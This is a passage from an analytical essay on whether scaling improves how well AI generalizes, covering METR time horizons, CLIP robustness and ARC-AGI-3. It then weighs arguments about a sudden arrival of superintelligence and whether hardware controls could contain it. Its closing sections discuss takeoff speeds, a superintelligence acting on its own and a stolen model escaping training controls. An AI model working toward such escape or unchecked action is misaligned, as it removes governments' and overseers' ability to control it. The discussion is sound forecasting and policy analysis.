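A brain isn't infinitely large, so its size should reduce the data it needs by less than this. Knoche estimated that the brain is about 15 times as large as a leading model, while Patel's figures of 100 trillion synapses and 5 trillion parameters put it at 20 times. Making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger divides the parameter term by about 2.5, so the model needs about 4.2 times less data for the same loss, or 3.9 times less with the corrected constants. But dividing the 100,000-fold gap in text between Llama 3 and a 13-year-old by four leaves a gap of more than 20,000-fold, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

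The calculation depends on starting from a compute-optimal model. Companies often train a small model on much more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward, and its size then limits it more. If it trained on ten times the compute-optimal amount for its size, an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/29 as much data, under either set of constants. The network in a self-driving car may also be small for the amount of data it trains on, so size could matter more there than it does for text. But a factor of 29 isn't nearly enough to close the text gap either.

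Knoche can also appeal to more than size. Rereading the same text saves nearly another factor of four, so if the two savings multiply, the combined factor is about 16. Better priors could save more. The scaling law describes one way of training on text, and a learner that starts with useful knowledge would have different constants. People could therefore be on a different curve because of what they start with rather than because they learn in a better way, and Patel's calculation doesn't separate the two explanations.

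A bigger problem with using the law to judge generalization is that it predicts loss on new text from the same sources as the training text. That is like testing the grocer's fruit sorter in the shop. A larger sorter might need only a quarter as many photographs to learn that a green mat means an apple, but it would still fail at the market.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Accuracy under changed conditions isn't quite the right measure of robustness, because more accurate models usually do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by comparing 204 networks and working out how accuracy on ordinary pictures usually relates to accuracy on changed ones. They then defined:

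effective robustness = accuracy in changed conditions − accuracy that the usual relationship predicts

Suppose fruit sorters that score 80% in the shop usually score 60% at the market, and those that score 90% usually score 74%. We would then expect a sorter that scores 85% in the shop to score about 67% at the market. If it scores 67%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats the 80% sorter in both places. If it scores 79%, its effective robustness is the extra 12 points.

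Most of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on naturally occurring changes. Larger and more varied training sets sometimes gave a little. A year later, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the network trained on captioned web pictures, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They compared it with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that was exactly as accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

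| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New photographs collected in much the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

These gains are huge, and they don't come from higher accuracy on ordinary tests. But ResNet-101 had trained almost entirely on photographs, while the web is full of sketches and cartoons, so a test that was out-of-distribution for ResNet-101 may have resembled the other network's training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) found that the variety of the training pictures contributed most to the gains, and that training with captions instead of labels made little or no difference.

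Two later experiments removed pictures from a similar web collection and retrained CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the pictures most like the test pictures, until the closest remaining matches were no more similar than ImageNet's. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by several of the same researchers, separated natural photographs from renditions. Networks trained on only one kind did much worse on the other, so a good part of CLIP's success depended on seeing pictures in the same style during training.

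The two results are compatible, since a network trained without the sketches most like the test pictures can still learn from the other sketches. CLIP is more reliable than ResNet-101 on the pictures people are likely to give it, but much of the improvement came from adding the kinds of pictures used in the tests to the training data. Some of the improvement probably had another source, because the best networks also coped with the LAION-C distortions, which hardly ever occur online.

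### Tasks that take people a day

The best-known trend for language models measures how long a task they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's success from that time. We can write such a curve as:

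chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours should complete 90% of three-hour tasks and half of 27-hour ones. The horizon is measured in human time, not in how long the model itself works.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. According to METR (2026), the horizon on its original tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

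The growth rate of the time horizon seems more reliable than its length in hours. METR's analysis treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some people fail and few people try each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this kind of uncertainty and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Long tasks are a particular weakness because, as of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

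A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated some of the earlier progress, but it can't explain much of the growth in time horizons since March 2025, when the best models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

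It is less clear whether the growth reflects better generalization. A long task gives a model more chances to go wrong, so finishing one usually requires noticing mistakes and recovering from them, which probably helps in unfamiliar situations too. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, for which companies can generate practice problems and check answers automatically. A model could get much better at them by training on more tasks of this kind.

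*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives some evidence for that explanation. Epoch AI found a speedup on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If models had simply become better at generalizing, we would expect a speedup there too. Epoch AI warns that it could have missed a speedup on WeirdML because it has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models.

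### When nobody can check the answer automatically

Most of these tests use verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November update also included some open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

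*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested open-ended work in more detail. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computers for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would conference submissions, and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

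The agent did all the engineering without help, and its first ideas were close to the ones the authors had followed. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with over half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

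The researchers who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them, which may have made them harsher. They had also spent months on their own answers, and nobody gave another researcher the same six days. Most people couldn't write a good conference paper in that time. The experiment shows that these models were bad at judging their own research, but not that people in general would have done better. It also can't show whether the gap is growing, because the researchers ran it only once.

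Models can complete some open-ended tasks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store, with one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where some login details were. That task has no single right answer, but thousands of people have described how to do it. An original research question lacks both an answer key and a well-known procedure, so it is hard to tell which absence causes models' difficulty.

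AI agents do worse on everyday work inside AI companies than METR's time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers its agents' performance on the company's own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only a quarter of complex coding tasks for running trained models, and they completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If k were 1, a 27-hour horizon would predict about 90% success on three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that the horizon for 80% success is 33 times as long on METR's scale as in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

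Naam's METR figures are extrapolations from another index of AI capability, so the ratios are rough. Some of the company's tasks may also be impossible to complete as described, and its staff may be quick because they know the code. Still, models seem to succeed much less often on real work, even after we allow for how long it takes people. We would expect this if some of the skill models show on benchmarks doesn't transfer to messier versions of the same job.

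### Wider training or better generalization?

A company can raise its scores by buying training data for more skills or by building a model that generalizes better, and the published scores may look the same. Private tasks help a little to distinguish the two. The answers to the questions from unpublished papers couldn't have been in the agent's training data, and the same is true of most hidden ARC games. But a model could still have been trained on similar tasks.

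Training several models on identical data is much more informative. If a model that is larger or uses a new method matches the others in ordinary conditions but does better in changed ones, wider data can't be the reason. Patel and Han's experiment with small models could be adapted by adding tests under changed conditions, though only the companies can afford to run it with large models.

For models whose training data is secret, researchers can write variants of the same question and measure how much a model's score drops when the wording or layout changes. Humanity's First Exam does this, but it has only existed since November. A new version for each generation of models would show whether that drop is shrinking, provided people took the same variants.

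They could also track models' progress in a field for which no company buys data, such as grading cheese. If models improved at that almost as fast as at programming, the best explanation would be that they transfer more of what they learn. But it would be hard to keep the field neglected, because a popular test of cheese grading would soon give companies a reason to train on it.

Scaling has clearly narrowed the gap between what people and models can do. There is much less evidence that it has narrowed the gap in how well they generalize from the same experience, because the fastest trends come from comparisons that don't control for what the models trained on.

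| Trend | What it measures | Direction | Is training exposure controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Loss on text like the training text | Falls predictably with size and data | Yes, but conditions don't change |
| CLIP compared with ResNet-101 | Accuracy on changed pictures at equal ordinary accuracy | Up sharply in 2021 | Only in later experiments, which traced much of the gain to familiar styles |
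| ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize | Success and efficiency in unfamiliar games | Up from 30% in July 2026 to 100% in November, partly because models could remember more | Partly: the games are private, but companies may train on similar ones |
| Time horizons, from Kinniment and colleagues | Length of task that a model completes half the time | Doubling about every 3.6 months | No |
| WeirdML V2, from Epoch AI | Unusual machine-learning problems | No clear speedup | Partly: recent training hasn't focused on this setup |
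| Humanity's First Exam | Consistency across variants and repeated tries | One date only: 85.8% for the best five models | Partly: the questions are new |
| Research papers, from Kirgis and colleagues | Open-ended research | One date only: authors rejected both papers | Partly: the questions were unpublished |
| Robots with unfamiliar objects | Success at household chores | Better in some newer models, but without a common test | No |

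## Does a gap in generalization imply a sudden arrival of general AI?

Some people who doubt that scaling will close the gap expect a new idea to close it instead, and to bring general AI almost at once. General AI here means a system that can learn any job a person can, without anyone redesigning it for each one. The argument has five steps:

1. People generalize better than today's AI because they learn in a different way, so more of the same training won't close the gap.
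2. One missing mechanism explains most of the difference.
3. The mechanism will need little computation once someone finds it.
4. The world already has enough hardware to run it.
5. AI will therefore go very quickly from unimpressive to far better than people.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends something close to all five. Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that someone will find it in perhaps 5 to 25 years. One gaming graphics card would then be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Going from the first impressive result to superintelligence, which works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years.

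A chain of steps like this is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who is 60% sure of each of the first four steps, given the ones before it, should be 13% sure of all four (0.6⁴). Someone who is 90% sure of each should be 66% sure of all four. These odds apply only to this argument, since general AI could also arrive suddenly in some other way.

### Is one mechanism missing?

The brain is the best evidence for a missing mechanism. Byrnes points out that the cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and that people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for most of that. A person can take up industrial design with the brain they already have, but engineers still do a lot of work to fit AI to a new industry.

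A very general way of learning exists that nobody fully understands, but it may not depend on a single mechanism. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. The brain could therefore rely on, say, 20 separate innovations, and researchers who rediscovered them one by one would make AI smarter in stages.

Byrnes replies that the early stages wouldn't impress anyone, because language models would already do better. Another commenter compares the problem to copying a steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that worked, but someone copying the finished one might not have a working engine until the last piece was in place. The same could be true of copying a brain, but then a sudden arrival would depend on the order in which researchers happened to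 find the pieces.

Test results don't point clearly to one missing mechanism either. The best image networks cope with entirely new distortions but not with tiny deliberate changes, and models that master unfamiliar games still miscount coffee mugs. These failures could still share a hidden cause, such as lacking the principle that Sutskever has in mind but hasn't disclosed. Patel's scaling calculation doesn't settle the matter, since people may start with better priors.

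### Would the mechanism be cheap?

Byrnes's case for cheap general AI rests mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* treats 10¹⁴ calculations per second as a very conservative upper limit. A high-end gaming card, the RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ per second. The same post argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

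A commenter objects that graphics cards run neural circuits very differently from brains. Only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and a graphics card may be bad at that kind of computation. Sutskever also says nerve cells may do more computing than we think.

Training the AI is harder than running it. At 10¹⁴ calculations per second, 18 years of experience would take 5.7 × 10²² calculations, which would take a gaming card running at full speed about 22 years. Byrnes expects that running many experiences in parallel and skipping the time that people waste would shorten this a great deal. Even so, *Foom & Doom 1* says that training on a single card might take many months, and predicts that researchers will use something like ten data-center processors instead. Those are still cheap and almost impossible for a government to track.

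Even if these figures are far too low, enough hardware could still exist, but a small team could not afford it. One commenter estimates that buying as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher, the cost rises to $200 million, which a large AI company could pay but a small team could not. An earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, put the chance that training would cost under $10 million at more than 25%.

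Knoche doubts that the mechanism would take little computation. Most known ways of getting more from each example, such as imagined practice, computer-generated documents and larger networks, use more computation, but there are exceptions. When Lee and colleagues first trained a language model on abstract patterns, it then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Knoche expects easy gains like this to run out, and thinks training general AI would probably take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best gaming card.

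Byrnes answered that sample efficiency was never the main reason for the low estimate, and disputed that people learn from few examples because they practice in their imagination. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, trained on 40 million games. At one minute per game, a person would need 76 years without sleep to play that many in their head. People also mostly stop taking in their surroundings while they replay something, so mental practice takes time away from learning from real events.

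This is a good reason to think that people need far less practice than AlphaZero, even counting practice in their heads. It doesn't show that they need less computation, because each second of human thought may already involve a lot of it. We could learn from a gap in generalization that a better method exists and still know almost nothing about how much computation that method needs. The argument for a sudden arrival depends on that amount, which has to be estimated from neuroscience, where the estimates are much less certain.

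### Would a weaker version come first?

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden arrival. He argued that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something first, and that a worse version of general AI would already have a huge effect. He therefore expected the world to change a great deal before the most powerful systems appear.

AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a test proposed by Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% now. AI Impacts also looked for times when output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. One candidate is between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but estimates of world output for that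 period are little better than guesses.

Sudden breakthroughs happen in individual technologies. Byrnes accepts that they are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but lists wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as examples. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tons and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, some 3,400 times its weight. Nuclear physics has a threshold that determines whether a chain reaction sustains itself or dies out, but it isn't clear that learning has one.

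In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt applied Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. The first version of a new method would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. Someone with a very large computing cluster would get it working first, possibly by combining it with a language model. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

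Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would skip the useful middle stage. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but a brain-like learner would have to work everything out from scratch. It would get little attention until it could do something language models couldn't, and by then it would be nearly finished. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to get far beyond it.

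The history of Go contains evidence for both sudden and gradual arrival. During one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to slightly above the best in roughly 25 hours. Greenblatt cites this run but warns that a single run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He also notes that the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer. Go programs as a whole took many years to get through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If general AI were similar, a company with a lot of spare hardware could cross that range quickly, but a small team couldn't.

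Byrnes also compared the core of intelligence to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might be elegant even though nobody had found one. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Formal proofs are far longer than ordinary ones, so a short proof may still exist.

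The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's expectation that language models will help find the new method only as research tools, like search engines. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might contribute much more. Existing AI would then be changing research before the new method arrived, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. Byrnes isn't sure that this matters, since the greater danger would still begin with the new method, whoever found it.

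### Was the ARC-AGI-3 jump sudden?

The top score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.43% in May 2026 to 99.9% in September, and no company announced a new paradigm. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so about 37 points of the 99-point rise came from the provider adapter, which let it remember more.

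That split is only approximate, because nobody has published an adapter score for the May model on the private games. Memory made a bigger difference at lower reasoning effort. At the low setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter, so someone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

The scoring may also have made the rise look steeper. Researchers have long argued about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Skeptics think many of these jumps are artifacts of the metric. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's mistakes are independent, improving from 80% to 95% accuracy on each digit will raise its test score from 11% to 60%. With credit for each digit, the same progress looks smooth. The usual reply is that a sum with one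 wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so a jump in fully correct answers can matter even if the underlying skill improved steadily.

Two features of ARC-AGI-3's scoring could produce such a jump. Because it squares efficiency, a player that needs eight times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1.6% for a level, and each halving of its actions then raises this to 6%, 25% and 100%. The extra weight on later levels matters too, because a player that gets stuck never reaches them. If a player has the same chance of finishing every level it reaches and always matches the human baseline when it does, its average score on a five-level game is:

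| Chance of finishing each level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

The squaring probably didn't matter much, since leading models that understand a game usually play it about as efficiently as people. The order of the levels could matter more. But if we work backward from the scores with the standard harness, 0.43% corresponds to finishing about 6% of the levels reached, and 62.7% to about 88%. That is still a large improvement in four months, so the scoring can't account for most of it.

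The games themselves may have a threshold. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan, and can fail a level by failing at any one of these. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed a level because it never combined the two keys it had worked out. A modest improvement in the weakest of these abilities could turn many failures into successes without any new mechanism.

The jump therefore gives only limited support to Byrnes. It shows that an ability can go from nearly absent to better than most people's within months. But the models that made the jump came from large companies with a lot of hardware, and two models in July had intermediate scores. The result also counts somewhat against the view that continuity guarantees plenty of warning, since the May score gave very little.

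### Would the effects be sudden too?

A sudden jump in a capability doesn't always cause an equally sudden jump in its effects. The atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful for its weight than ordinary bombs, but five months earlier, nearly 300 planes carrying ordinary firebombs had burned down a larger area of Tokyo than the atomic bomb destroyed in Hiroshima. It mattered enormously that one plane could now do what had previously taken a fleet, but air raids were already destroying cities before the atomic bomb existed.

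Sutskever expects something like this gap between capability and effects. In the interview with Patel, he described the goal as a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn. Its makers would release it gradually, and copies would learn to be programmers or doctors by doing those jobs. Patel pointed out that the copies could pool what they learned, which people can't do, so the system as a whole might become superintelligent without redesigning itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but found its speed hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds.

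Byrnes expects nearly the opposite, with superintelligence appearing in a world much like today's. He thinks developers would have little reason to sell an early version, because the same engineers could make it much better within months, and they wouldn't need revenue to pay for more hardware. In that case the effects could be as sudden as the capability, because a superintelligence could act on its own without waiting for companies to find uses for it. An economic measure like Christiano's might not show any change beforehand.

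Effects can also be fast without being sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. It describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

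Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the gap. Bouchard lists generalization, learning from few examples and continual learning among several unsolved research problems, and considers general AI very unlikely within five to ten years. Knoche presented Byrnes and Bouchard as drawing nearly opposite conclusions, but Byrnes objected that the two views seemed quite compatible. Their forecasts overlap, since Byrnes's range is 5 to 25 years. They differ more on how much warning there would be and how worried we should be.

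Bouchard's conclusion also needs an extra premise. Not knowing what AI is missing is more a reason to be uncertain about when general AI will arrive than to expect it late, because nobody knows how long the missing ingredient will take to find. Bouchard accepts that progress in basic science is hard to predict. Knoche adds that AI could replace many workers even if it always needed 100 times as much data as people, because running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary.

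In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This might overcome the gap, but Patel leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently can do it. Researchers can check a new training method by running it on less data and measuring the result, and models are good at problems with a clear check. But testing ideas at full scale is expensive, and choosing which ones to test takes the kind of judgment that the agents given two unpublished research questions lacked. If the plan works, progress could speed up sharply at the end, but only after AI had taken over much of the research.

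### What could limits on hardware prevent?

Advanced chips and large data centers are much easier to find than ideas, so some people hope that governments can control dangerous AI by controlling hardware. If Byrnes is right, this won't help much, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. *Foom & Doom 1* also calls it unrealistic to regulate people who publish small experiments. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out how to make brain-like AI safe before anyone can build it.

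If Knoche is right, controls on training would still work, because training general AI would take far more hardware than a small group could hide. Knoche is less sure about controls on running it. A finished model can be much smaller than the system that produced it, so a stolen copy might run on a gaming card. But it probably couldn't improve itself much, because continuous learning would take more computing power than the card has.

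If Sutskever is right, limits on large data centers probably wouldn't stop someone from discovering a better way to learn. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and the first transformer experiments used at most 64 processors from 2017, which Sutskever puts at about two of today's. But he also thinks that much more computing helps in building the very best system, so the limits could still affect who turns the discovery into a powerful product. They would also constrain the plan Patel describes, because automated researchers need hardware both to run on and to test their ideas. If Bouchard is right, general AI is some years away even without hardware limits, though limits could still slow the development of the less general systems that companies are building now.

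Greenblatt's view implies that hardware limits would work at first but eventually stop working. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first general AI needs 1,000 times the smallest amount of computing a government can track, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third every year. The limits would cover general AI for a little over six years, or for three years if the requirement fell to a tenth every year. The speed of later improvements therefore matters as much as the size of the first system. A government could use that time to develop other safeguards, but only if it noticed the first system when it appeared.
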